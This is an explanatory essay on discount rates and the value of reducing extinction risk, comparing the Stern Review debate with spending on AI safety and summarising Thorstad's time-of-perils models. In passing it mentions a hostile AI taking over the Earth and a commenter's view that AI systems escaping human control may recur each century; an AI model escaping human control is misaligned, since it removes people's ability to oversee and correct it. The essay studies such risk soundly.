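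*Reflections on the Stern Review*, a two-part reply to the critics, defended the Review on grounds that do not depend on a single total for damages. The first part, *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), emphasizes separate estimates of what warming would do to water, sea levels and extreme weather. On this view, spending 1% of output a year is an insurance premium, and governments must judge whether the risks are worth insuring against. Weitzman dislikes the refusal to commit to one model but reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks Stern may prove right for the wrong reasons, because the best argument for strong action is a small chance of ruin that ordinary savings could not make up for. Nobody knows how large that chance is, which raises the separate problem of how to treat it.

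### Prescriptive and descriptive discounting

The numbers reflected a disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus about how to choose a discount rate. Stern took the prescriptive approach, which starts from ethical judgements about how much a later generation's welfare should count and how much inequality matters, and uses the Ramsey rule to derive the rate from them. Nordhaus took the descriptive approach, which chooses values of ρ and θ that reproduce the returns people actually earn on investments.

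Weitzman objects that the prescriptive approach lets a few economists replace the public's preferences with their own. Dietz and Stern answer that economists cannot infer these preferences from markets, because hardly anyone trades assets over 100 or 150 years, market returns ignore environmental damage, and people who save for their own old age are not deciding what a society owes its descendants.

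The descriptive approach also yields more than one rate. Weitzman puts the return on short-term US government debt at about 1% a year after inflation and the return on shares at about 7%. Which rate applies depends on whether a project's benefits come mainly in good times. If climate damage takes a fixed percentage of output, preventing it brings the largest benefits when the economy is large, and the 7% applies. If the damage falls on coasts, farms and wildlife, it depends much less on how rich people are, and the lower rate deserves some weight. Weighting the two discount factors equally over a century gives an effective rate of 1.7%, so an economist can arrive near Stern's rate without accepting his ethics.

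### What experts recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed experts to find out how much they disagreed and on which points. In 2014 they wrote to 627 researchers who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They asked each to answer as if advising an international organisation on public projects with effects over more than a century, and to give a single long-run global value for each part of the Ramsey rule. They asked separately for a recommended discount rate and for the lowest and highest rates the expert would be comfortable with. The team used 197 replies, of which 185 contained numbers.

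| Question | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 1.7% | 1.6% | −2% | 5% |
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 8% |
| Curvature of utility (θ) | 1.35 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.4% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.3% | 2% | 0% | 10% |

The experts recommended rates from 0 to 10%, but 92% of them would be comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, and over three-quarters would accept 2%. They agreed less about ρ. Zero was the most common answer, and 38% chose a value between zero and Stern's 0.1%, but a few high answers pulled the mean up to 1.1%. On average, the experts wanted governments to give 62% of the weight to justice towards future generations and 38% to forecast market returns. Those who relied wholly on market returns recommended rates about two percentage points higher than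 those who relied wholly on justice.

Fewer than a third of the researchers gave numbers, and those selected included co-authors who may know little about discounting. However, a check on 38 people who answered late found no consistent bias in the rates they recommended.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written on the subject. Only 15 of the 29 who replied gave any numbers, so the comparison is weak. Their mean recommendation was 2.27%, the same as the economists', although their median ρ was zero. Nesje and colleagues then used the experts' median views in an updated version of a leading climate model and got a carbon price of just over $200 per ton of carbon dioxide. Stern's $310 was per ton of carbon, or about $85 per ton of carbon dioxide. The newer price is more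 than twice as high even though it uses a 2% discount rate, which is higher than Stern's, so most of the rise must come from changes in the model and from inflation.

Only about a fifth of the experts in either group recommended exactly the rate that the simple Ramsey rule gives when applied to their own answers. Economists on average recommended a rate about one percentage point lower. Many of them justified this by citing uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of nature.

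Experts who agree on a 2% discount rate would therefore agree on many questions about roads and dams, but they could still disagree about the value of the future. Suppose two experts use the simple rule with θ at 1 and arrive at 2%. One has a ρ of 0.1% and expects growth of 1.9%, while the other has 1% for both. With a steady population, no other hazard and Jones's starting welfare of 6, the future is worth about 4,200 present years to the first expert and 117 to the second. The invented $1 billion programme has a benefit-cost ratio of 42 for the first and 1.2 for the second.

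### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI safety resembles climate policy in that people pay now for benefits that may last forever, so a narrow gap between two uncertain rates can decide whether the spending is worthwhile. Dietz and Stern stress that a discount rate is suited to valuing small changes to a known path of growth, and they thought even severe warming might be too large a change to value this way. The main difference with AI is that the loss could be larger still, because extinction would end the path altogether.

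The next table shows how much this matters. It keeps Stern's growth of 1.3% and a steady population, and varies the two parameters he and his critics disputed. The second column gives the value of preventing a permanent 1% loss of consumption, as a multiple of the first year's loss. The third gives V, the value that extinction would destroy.

| Parameters | Permanent 1% loss | Extinction (V) | Benefit-cost ratio of the $1 billion programme |
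|---|---|---|---|
| ρ + m = 0.1%, θ = 1 | 1,000 | 3,167 | 32 |
| ρ + m = 0.1%, θ = 2 | 71 | 1,155 | 12 |
| ρ + m = 1.5%, θ = 1 | 67 | 76 | 0.8 |
| ρ + m = 1.5%, θ = 2 | 36 | 72 | 0.7 |

Raising θ to 2, the kind of change Dasgupta wanted, divides the value of preventing the 1% loss by 14 but the value of preventing extinction by less than 3. When θ is high, a 1% loss of consumption counts for little because rich descendants would hardly notice it, but their being alive still counts for at least as much as the lives of people today. Raising ρ + m to 1.5% sharply reduces both values. An economist who accepts Stern's near-zero ρ and relies on a higher θ to avoid extreme climate conclusions therefore still gets very large values for reducing AI risk.

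On Stern's parameters, removing a 0.1% chance of extinction, the level of AI risk that Greaves and MacAskill assume, would be worth about three years of the world's entire output. This conclusion is as extreme as Nordhaus's about the wrinkle, but it is harder to dismiss as absurd, because the loss would be everyone's life rather than $130 out of $130,000 in consumption per person.

The argument for investing first and dealing with the problem later is also much weaker for AI risk. Capital can compensate people for a warmer climate, since people with more machines, better schools and more money can build sea walls or move, but after extinction nobody would be left to compensate. Delay makes sense only if the danger is far off, or if later spending would reduce it more cheaply.

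The two cases also differ in timing. Most of the damage in Stern's total falls on people born centuries from now, whereas forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly concern this century, when many people now alive could be victims. For someone with 40 years left to live, those years are worth 39 present years at Stern's 0.1% and 30 at Nordhaus's 1.5%. If everyone alive had 40 years left and only they counted, the $1 billion programme would return 30 to 40 cents on the dollar at either rate.

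## Whether later welfare should count for less

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about pure time preference, ρ. This is an ethical question, so no forecast could have settled it. According to Ord, philosophers almost all think ρ should be zero, while economists often use about 1% a year by default.

### Other reasons to discount

Many people who discount the future do so for reasons other than pure time preference (ρ). The table compares it with three other reasons, which affect the value of preventing extinction in different ways.

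| Reason to discount | Where it enters the calculation | Effect on the value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Later people will be richer | θg in the Ramsey rule | Lowers the value of an extra dollar, but not of a life |
| Later people may not exist | The hazard rate m | Lowers it |
| The money could earn a return | The return on other investments | Raises the cost of spending now, but leaves the benefit alone |
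| The benefit comes later | ρ | Lowers it |

A discount rate that combines these reasons gives wrong results over long periods. In *An attack on the social discount rate*, the philosopher Derek Parfit objects to discounting for time in place of discounting for uncertainty, because the chance that a prediction is true does not fall by a fixed percentage each year. Someone who discounted by 1% a year purely to allow for extinction would have to believe that the chance of anyone being alive in 2,000 years is less than one in 400 million.

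Nordhaus and others used investment returns to argue for spending on the climate later. Hilary Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that a project can be better than spending the money on consumption and still be worse than another investment. The return on capital helps with the choice between investments, but it does not make a life in 2126 worth less than a life in 2026.

### The argument for equal weight

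The argument for setting ρ at zero has four premises:

1. The value of a benefit depends on how much better it makes someone's life, and perhaps on how needy or deserving that person is.
2. The date alone changes none of these things. Curing a headache does as much good in one year as in another, if the sufferer and the circumstances are the same.
3. The calculation already allows separately for wealth, uncertainty and investment returns.
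4. A planner who weighs outcomes for everyone should use the weights that reflect their value.

It follows that a planner should give equal welfare equal weight at every date. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted this, as did Ramsey, who called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. John Rawls, a prominent critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference, so the view is not limited to the British utilitarianism to which Nordhaus attributed Stern's position.

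Greaves describes two further arguments. One, from the economist Tyler Cowen, concerns a woman, Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. Her life would be slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life seems obviously the better outcome. Yet with ρ at 1%, a life a hundred years later gets 37% of the weight, so Sarah's would have to be 2.7 times as good to make up for the delay. A critic might reply that someone born a century later would be a different person, but the example would be less fanciful if Sarah began as a frozen embryo.

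The other argument, which the philosopher John Broome has pressed, concerns consistency. If the 1% rate also applied to the past, a death 500 years ago would be worse than 140 deaths today. Few people accept that, so defenders of discounting usually apply it only to the future. But then their judgements change as time passes. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts a doughnut by 60% for each day he has to wait but values past and present doughnuts equally. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday (worth 0.4) to two on Wednesday (worth 0.32). By Wednesday he would rather have had the two, and he could have predicted this regret. Greaves thinks such regret is arguably less serious than making a plan and then reversing it.

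### A billion years of damage

Ord gives the example of a harm that begins in 500 years and then does the same damage every year for a billion years. Ord says that at a 1% discount rate, this is less bad than a single year of the same damage today.

The arithmetic is right. At a 1% annual discount rate, a constant stream of welfare that starts now and never ends is worth 1/0.01, or 100 present years. Delaying it by 500 years multiplies its value by e^(−5), or 0.0067, which leaves 0.67 of a year. Ending the stream after a billion years doesn't visibly change this figure. Any such stream that starts more than about 460 years from now is worth less than one present year.

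| ρ | Present value of a billion years of damage, starting in 500 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 billion years |
| 0.1% | 607 years |
| 0.5% | 16 years |
| 1% | 0.67 of a year |
| 1.5% | 13 days |

*The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 essay, gives a similar example with people. At a 1% discount rate, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for less than a third as much as one person's welfare today.

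These examples are strong evidence against a constant 1% discount rate, but much weaker evidence against giving distant people some smaller, fixed weight. If each year after the 500th counted for a five-hundredth of a present year, the billion years of damage would still be as bad as two million years of the same damage now.

### Sacrifice by the present generation

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a zero rate demands too much of people now alive. By his calculation, which Greaves reports, they might have to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer than they are. That makes the demand harder to accept than the utilitarian demand that rich people give most of their money to the poor.

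In the simple savings model that Dasgupta used against Stern, the best saving rate is (R − ρ)/(θR), where R is the annual return on investment. With ρ at zero, this is 1/θ, or two-thirds when θ is 1.5. With a 4% return, raising ρ to 1% lowers saving only to 50%. Lowering it to Britain's 15% takes a ρ of 3.1%, at which a death in 100 years counts for less than a twentieth of a death today. Critics of Arrow's argument prefer to raise θ or, like Dietz and Stern, to allow for technical progress.

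Cowen and Parfit reply that people can value future welfare equally without being committed to maximising total value. A person can think that a stranger's child matters as much as their own and still deny that morality requires them to give away most of their income. A limit on how much a generation has to give up would express this worry directly. Such a limit would hardly affect the invented $1 billion programme, which costs a hundred-thousandth of the world's yearly output, but it could matter for larger demands, such as giving up three years of world output, which is what removing a 0.1% risk of extinction is worth on Stern's parameters.

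In a lecture in the mid-1990s, Arrow described generations that accept a duty to treat everyone equally but do not feel bound to sacrifice everything for it. He modeled saving as a game between such generations and found that they would in effect discount the whole future exponentially. In this account, a constant discount rate describes how people who fall short of their own ideal would behave, and gives no reason to think that later lives matter less.

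### Special obligations to people close to us

Another defence of discounting rejects the fourth premise, that a planner's weights should reflect only impartial value. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, Andreas Mogensen says that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. Parents may likewise favour their children, and their grandchildren somewhat less. If the present generation did the same for all its descendants, it would give less weight to each generation as the relationship became more distant. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

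One difficulty is that most future people are not any one person's descendants. A European choosing between helping poor Africans today and helping poor Africans in 2126 is related to neither group, so kinship gives no reason to prefer the earlier one. Mogensen answers that humanity as a whole may have reasons that no single member has. Suppose two mothers can rescue two of three drowning children only by working together. Each has one child in the water, and the third is a stranger to both. Together they have most reason to save their own two, although neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Similarly, the next generation consists of the present generation's children, and no future person is a stranger to humanity as a whole.

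Kinship supports extra concern for near generations, but it cannot support a constant discount rate. It adds to the concern that people owe everyone, so even a very distant descendant should count for at least as much as an unrelated person alive today. At 1.5% a year, someone living in 500 years has a weight of 1/1,710. Anyone who justified that weight by kinship would have to value their own community's welfare at more than 1,700 times that of living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive. He thinks the weight should never fall below about 1/500, and concedes that very large future populations could dominate the calculation even at that weight.

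Kinship also mostly permits partiality rather than requiring it. Under common-sense morality, parents may, but need not, buy their child an expensive present when a cheaper one would let them help children in extreme poverty. So a donor does nothing wrong by giving distant people more weight than the minimum required.

*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) defends the bolder view that closeness in time itself strengthens the duty to help, whether or not the people are related. Lloyd's main example is a person in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 people in 70 years. When Lloyd described the case, many people thought it right to save the 5,000. Ramsey's complaint about weak imagination does not easily explain this, since people don't picture 5,000 strangers today much more vividly than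 6,000 strangers in 70 years.

But the intuition supports only a small rate. Preferring to save the 5,000 requires a discount rate of about 0.26% a year. At 1%, the later missile would have to threaten about 10,000 people before stopping it became the better choice. Some of the preference may also come from doubt that a missile due to fire in 70 years will do so, although the example treats the launch as certain.

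Lloyd also rejects a constant discount rate for the long term. At 1%, saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people about 2,100 years from now, and any other positive rate gives the same result at some date. The weight on later welfare must therefore level off above zero, which means that plans can reverse. Suppose the weight falls by 1.5% a year towards a floor of 1/500. A planner today would rather save 150 people in 600 years than 100 people in 500 years. In 500 years' time, a planner applying the same weights from that date would save the 100.

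Economists often treat such reversals as irrational. Mogensen replies that successive generations are different people with different loyalties, so no single agent is being inconsistent. Lloyd compares this to the case of a man who has a duty to support his wife's archaeology and, after she dies and he remarries, has a duty to support his second wife's cancer research instead. These replies are convincing for generations, but less so for a government that expects its own officials to finish what it started.

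How much a floor matters depends on the size of the future and the price of protecting it. Lloyd uses a low estimate for preventing extinction by engineered diseases, in which $3,500 secures 500 future lives, and compares it with malaria nets, which save about one life for the same money. The nets do more good if distant lives have a weight somewhat below 1/500, which Lloyd finds plausible. With a weight of 1/500 and Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety still does eight times as much good as nets if there are 10^14 lives to come. If it reduced the risk by only a hundredth as much, as in the invented programme, nets would do about 12 times as much good. With 10^24 lives to come, AI safety would do far more good than nets in either case.

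### The preferences of present citizens

A democratic argument for discounting is that governments should act on their citizens' preferences, and citizens prefer benefits sooner. The evidence for that preference mostly concerns people's own lives. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) argues that such impatience may be irrational, but so is caring about a basketball team, and a theory that counts satisfied preferences must count both. This defence does not apply between generations, because the people who wait are not the people who benefit. Lloyd cites two surveys that support treating the two cases separately. In one, people who were more impatient about their own affairs discounted public benefits less, and in the other there was no relationship.

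Surveys give conflicting evidence on whether people value other people's lives less when those lives are further in the future. In a 2003 study by the psychologist Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. In another question, 54% chose a programme that saved 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years over one that saved 55 now and 105 in 25 years, even though the second saved ten more people. That choice implies a discount rate of at least 0.8% a year.

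Lloyd reconciled the answers by distinguishing how bad a death is from how strong the duty to prevent it is. Frederick was more cautious, as he thought that merely asking people to trade present lives for future ones might suggest to them that they ought to discount, and that respondents might doubt whether a programme would deliver its promised benefits a century later.

Even if the public wants 1.2%, the answers cover a century at most and don't support extending that rate over thousands of years. The argument also depends on governments' duty to act for voters. Voters don't include future people, who have the most at stake, and a private donor to AI safety has no similar duty to follow the median voter.

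### The need for a finite total

Unlike kinship, the wish to avoid an infinite total fits a constant exponential rate well, but any positive rate would satisfy it. Greaves notes that the theorems about infinite futures give no reason to object even to a ρ of 10^-100 per cent a year.

### What ρ changes in the $1 billion example

To isolate ρ, suppose population and welfare per person stay constant. The table gives the programme's benefit-cost ratio under two assumptions about the yearly chance of some other catastrophe.

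| Position on later welfare | Ratio if the other risk is 0.1% a year | Ratio if it is 0.001% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (ρ = 0) | 10 | 1,000 |
| A tiny rate, to keep the total finite (0.0001%) | 10 | 909 |
| Economists' common default (1%) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Median answer in Frederick's survey (1.2%) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Constant 1.5% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Weight falls by 1.5% a year towards a floor of 1/500 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
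| Rate that brings saving down to 15% (3.1%) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the other risk is 0.1% a year, discounting later welfare at 1% a year instead of weighting it equally divides the ratio by 11, which is enough to change whether this programme passes. But if the cut in risk is a hundred times as large, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, the programme passes in every row. The disagreement about how much a given sum can reduce risk therefore matters more than the disagreement about ρ.

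If the other risk is 0.001% a year, the same change in ρ divides the ratio by 1,000. The floor makes almost no difference in the first column, because humanity is unlikely to last long enough for the distant years to add much. In the second column it raises the ratio from 0.7 to 2.7, so the programme passes.

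## How the yearly chance of catastrophe limits the value of the future

A planner who values future welfare as much as present welfare still has to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it. If the yearly hazard is a constant m, civilisation survives to year t with probability e^(−mt). This has the same effect as discounting future welfare at a rate of m, so if welfare stays steady, the future is worth 1/m years of welfare at the present level.

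A small yearly risk of extinction adds up to a serious danger over a century. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction per century, because 1 − e^(−0.1) is 0.095. A 20% chance per century is equivalent to 0.22% a year, and at that rate humanity's expected future is about 450 years.

| Chance of extinction per century | Yearly hazard rate | Expected years to come | Benefit-cost ratio of the $1 billion programme |
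|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.22% | 448 | 4.5 |
| 9.5% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9,950 | 99.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1 million | 10,000 |

The first row treats Britain's 1% allowance for catastrophic risk as a literal yearly chance of catastrophe. The last row matches Greaves and MacAskill's "restricted" estimate of 10^14 future lives. At Stern's hazard rate, that estimate falls to 10^11, and AI safety's advantage over bednets falls from a factor of 4,000 to a factor of 4.

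The catastrophe rate and the rate of pure time preference discount future welfare in the same way, but the catastrophe rate is a forecast. Evidence can change the forecast, people can lower the risk, and the risk may differ from one century to the next. *The discount rate is not zero* reports Ord's view that welfare should be discounted only at the catastrophe rate, and that this rate must vary over time.

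### Why greater danger does not make the work more valuable

People usually do more about likely threats than unlikely ones, so a high chance of extinction seems to strengthen the case for reducing it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that it often doesn't. He starts from a model in Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), in which every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the future is worth:

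> v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

The expected value of the future is therefore four centuries of value if the risk per century is 20%, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. We can calculate the gain in three steps.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving it secures this century's v and everything after it, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r.
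3. The gain is f × r × v/r, which equals f × v.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whatever the size of the risk r. If r is 20%, halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. If r is 2%, halving it raises the chance by only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Removing all of this century's risk is worth at most one century.

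The result changes if an action cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of c points is worth c × v/r, so it is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. Pessimism about the risk therefore makes the work less valuable. The hypothetical $1 billion programme makes this kind of cut, so its ratio in the table rises as the risk falls.

Neither description is obviously right for AI safety. According to Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), Ord prefers the fixed fraction because the last few percentage points of a risk should be the hardest to remove. He also thinks a ceiling of one century fits the difficulty of the task. Halving this century's risk might mean giving up new technologies or living under much stricter surveillance.

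The value of one century is still large. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts this century's risk by a trillionth and so produces a trillionth of a century's value, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty. If a century contains ten billion lives, that is 0.01 lives. But if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI, cutting the risk by a trillionth costs ten cents, so $100 saves ten lives, 400 times as many as bednets save. This assumes that AI is the only danger. If AI contributes 0.1 percentage points of a 20% total risk, the same money removes one two-hundredth as much of the total and saves only twice as many lives as bednets. Thorstad's argument therefore defeats the claim that reducing extinction risk is worth astronomically more than anything else. Whether reducing it is a better use of money than bednets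 still depends on how much risk a dollar removes, and Thorstad accepts that further spending may be quite valuable.

### When each century is worth more than the last

Later centuries may have more people, living better lives. Thorstad tests three patterns of growth, in which the value of the Nth century from now is N, N² or N³ times the value of this one. Cubic growth could describe a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a constant speed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

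| Value of each century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% | Risk of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows with N | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Grows with N² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Grows with N³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth raises the value of the work in every column, but far more when the risk is low, because a civilisation facing high risk is unlikely to survive until the later centuries, when growth would have made the future most valuable. With quadratic growth, someone who believes the risk is 20% should value the same fractional cut in risk about 11,000 times less than someone who believes it is 0.2%.

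If value instead grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage each century, the total is finite only if growth is slow enough for the hazard to outweigh it. At a 20% risk per century, growth must stay below 25% a century, or only 0.22% a year, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. In the earlier example with θ at 0.7 and no constant ū, 2% growth in consumption raises welfare by 0.6% a year, or 82% a century, so the total is finite only if the hazard is above 45% a century. Pessimism about extinction therefore limits the value of the future only if welfare grows very slowly or eventually stops growing exponentially.

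Population growth can offset the hazard in the same way. Sittler calculates that a population that doubles every century would offset a 50% risk per century, and growth of 11% per century would offset a 10% risk. World population more than tripled in the last century, though it may soon stop growing.

### How long a reduction in risk lasts

A treaty or a safety method may protect people beyond the century in which they adopt it. On the constant-risk model, removing all risk for N centuries is worth N centuries. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. At a 20% risk, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

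Sittler reports some possibilities for permanent effects that Ord considers plausible, though such effects sound fanciful. The arms control developed for nuclear weapons might also apply to later dangers, and stable institutions could deal with new risks as they arise. Early work on the idea of existential risk might help later generations set priorities.

Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model in years instead of centuries so that an effect can last for any length of time. In one worked example, the yearly risk is 0.22% for a century and 0.01% afterwards, and the world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Without any action, the future is worth 5,117 present years. Halving the risk for five years adds 28.6 present years. Without the end date, it would add about 45.

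The report also calculates the value of a much smaller action, which cuts the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level. The next table gives the results for constant yearly value in days of the present world's existence. The time-of-perils column assumes that risk starts high and then falls to a low level.

| Years the cut lasts | Value if risk is constant | Value in a time of perils |
|---|---|---|
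| 1 | 0.04 days | 0.6 days |
| 5 | 0.2 days | 3.2 days |
| 50 | 1.7 days | 32 days |
| 500 | 11 days | 76 days |
| 2,000 | 16 days | 114 days |

Up to about 50 years, the value rises almost in proportion to the duration. After that, each extra year adds less, because humanity is less likely to be around to benefit and, in a time of perils, because most of the danger has passed.

Muñoz Morán doubts that effects often last more than 50 years. A law restricting AI computing power might not last past the next election, and somebody else might have done the same thing a few years later anyway. The second reason applies strongly to AI safety, where several companies and governments work on the same problems. Producing a research result that would otherwise have arrived in 2031 makes a difference for only a few years.

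But how long a cut in risk lasts matters much less than how fast value grows. In a time of perils, extending a cut from five years to 50 multiplies its value by ten. If value grows cubically instead of staying constant, the five-year cut is worth about six million times as much.

### The time of perils

The time-of-perils hypothesis, suggested by the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that a civilisation enters a dangerous period when it learns to destroy itself and becomes safe if it survives. If this is right, Thorstad's result changes greatly, because surviving this century could lead to a very long future instead of a few more dangerous centuries.

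Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level for good. The safe period is worth S = v(1 − s)/s, where s is the risk per century after the danger has passed. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth:

> f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than the value of one century. The second part is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by S, the value of reaching it. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, S is 9,999v. Removing all of this century's risk then raises the chance of reaching safety by 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percentage points, which is worth about 1,600v. If the 20% risk lasted forever, removing this century's risk would be worth 1v.

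The next table shows how quickly the gain disappears. It keeps the 20% risk and gives the value, in centuries, of removing all of this century's share.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 83 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 820 | 269 | 30 | 1 |

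A very large value therefore requires both a short dangerous period and a very safe future. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person should do almost anything to survive Saturday, but the second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens on Saturday, and so has little reason to give up enjoying the day to make it safer.

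Thorstad concludes that pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it, but if the dangerous period is short, this holds only for pessimism about the centuries that follow. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, removing this century's risk is worth 196v when the risk in each dangerous century is 2%, 1,600v when it is 20% and 2,500v when it is 50%. With N dangerous centuries, the value is highest when the risk in each is 1/N, which is 20% for a danger that lasts five centuries. Above that level, the value falls because humanity is too likely to die out in one of the later dangerous centuries.

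### Reasons to expect the danger to fall

The hypothesis needs an explanation for why risk would fall a thousandfold or more, and Thorstad finds the usual ones too weak. One is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by uniting. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either of them. It would have only 20 times as many as a country with a 5% share, whereas going from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction in risk. Another explanation is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for all risks together. An engineered disease or a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars.

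Thorstad mentions in a footnote that advanced AI might itself end the danger, but leaves the question aside. Commenters on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper objected that this is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. One of them, Wei Dai, asks what could cause a 10% risk in every century for ever. He argues that a civilisation that has discovered nearly all feasible technologies could build defences against every known danger without worrying about surprises. He thinks there is perhaps a 20% chance that some threat has no affordable defence. Another commenter, Gerald Monroe, expects the danger of AI systems escaping human control to recur each century as long as those systems are much more capable than people.

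Sittler traces the disagreement to two views about where risk comes from. If a few causes, such as wars and pandemics, account for most of the risk, then surviving a thousand centuries would be strong evidence that people had dealt with them, and the risk should fall. If the risk comes from an endless supply of new inventions, it need not fall, and even a risk of one in a million per century would leave less than a 0.005% chance of surviving a billion years. The supply may also be finite but large. If reaching technological maturity takes 500 inventions that each carry a 1% risk, humanity has a 0.7% chance of reaching it.

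A commenter on the forum essay *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* considers even a constant risk of 0.01% per century absurdly pessimistic, because it makes surviving for ten billion years practically impossible. Engineers routinely reduce failure rates by larger factors than the time of perils hypothesis requires. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since engineers can test aircraft to destruction and nobody can do that with a civilisation, but it does make a 0.01% floor on risk look arbitrary.

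Thorstad's case against the hypothesis shows that nobody has established it, not that it is false. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replies that even a 1% credence in very high stakes is enough. A 1% chance of the 1,600v case would add 16v to the expected value, far more than the 1v from constant risk.

### Whether economic growth makes the world safer

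Thorstad thinks the best argument for a time of perils comes from economics. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that extinction risk might follow the same path. In his model, society divides its workers between making consumer goods and making safety. The risk rises with the output of consumer goods and falls with the output of safety.

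Thorstad objects that consumption does not cause the risks that worry pessimists most. Burning more fuel warms the climate, but AI and engineered diseases become more dangerous as technology improves, however much people consume. Moving workers into safety may not help either, because some safety technologies are themselves dangerous. For example, a device that can deflect asteroids from the Earth can also steer them towards it. He adds that Aschenbrenner's curve assumes ideal policy, whereas safety is a global public good that each country would prefer others to pay for.

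Aschenbrenner has since rewritten the model with the economist Philip Trammell. The new version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025), argues that some economic growth is usually safer than none. It distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, such as a world with nuclear weapons, and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, such as by introducing an untested technology, and its total does not generally depend on how long the transition takes (*State vs step risk*).

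#### The hazard function

The December 2024 draft by Trammell and Aschenbrenner starts with state risk and makes the hazard depend on technology directly:

> h = h₀ × A^α × x^β

Here h is the yearly chance of extinction, A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they ignored safety, and x is the share of A they actually consume. Consumption is therefore A × x. People give up the rest, either by spending it on protection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The exponent α is above zero, so better technology raises h if x stays the same. The exponent β is larger than α, so h falls if people keep consumption constant and put every gain from new technology into safety.

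A planner chooses x each year to maximise expected welfare, discounted at a rate ρ that includes natural extinction risk as well as pure time preference. The planner should give up consumption until the last 1% costs as much welfare as it saves. If C is consumption, giving up 1% of it costs C^(1−θ)/100. It also lowers the hazard by β%, which saves β × h × F/100, where F is the expected value of the future. Setting the two equal gives:

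> h = C^(1−θ) / (β × F)

When θ is 2, doubling consumption halves the hazard even if F stays the same. Richer people buy more safety because giving up a dollar matters less to them, while dying is as bad as ever. When θ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls at a constant percentage rate, and the hazard summed over all time is finite, so humanity has some chance of never destroying itself.

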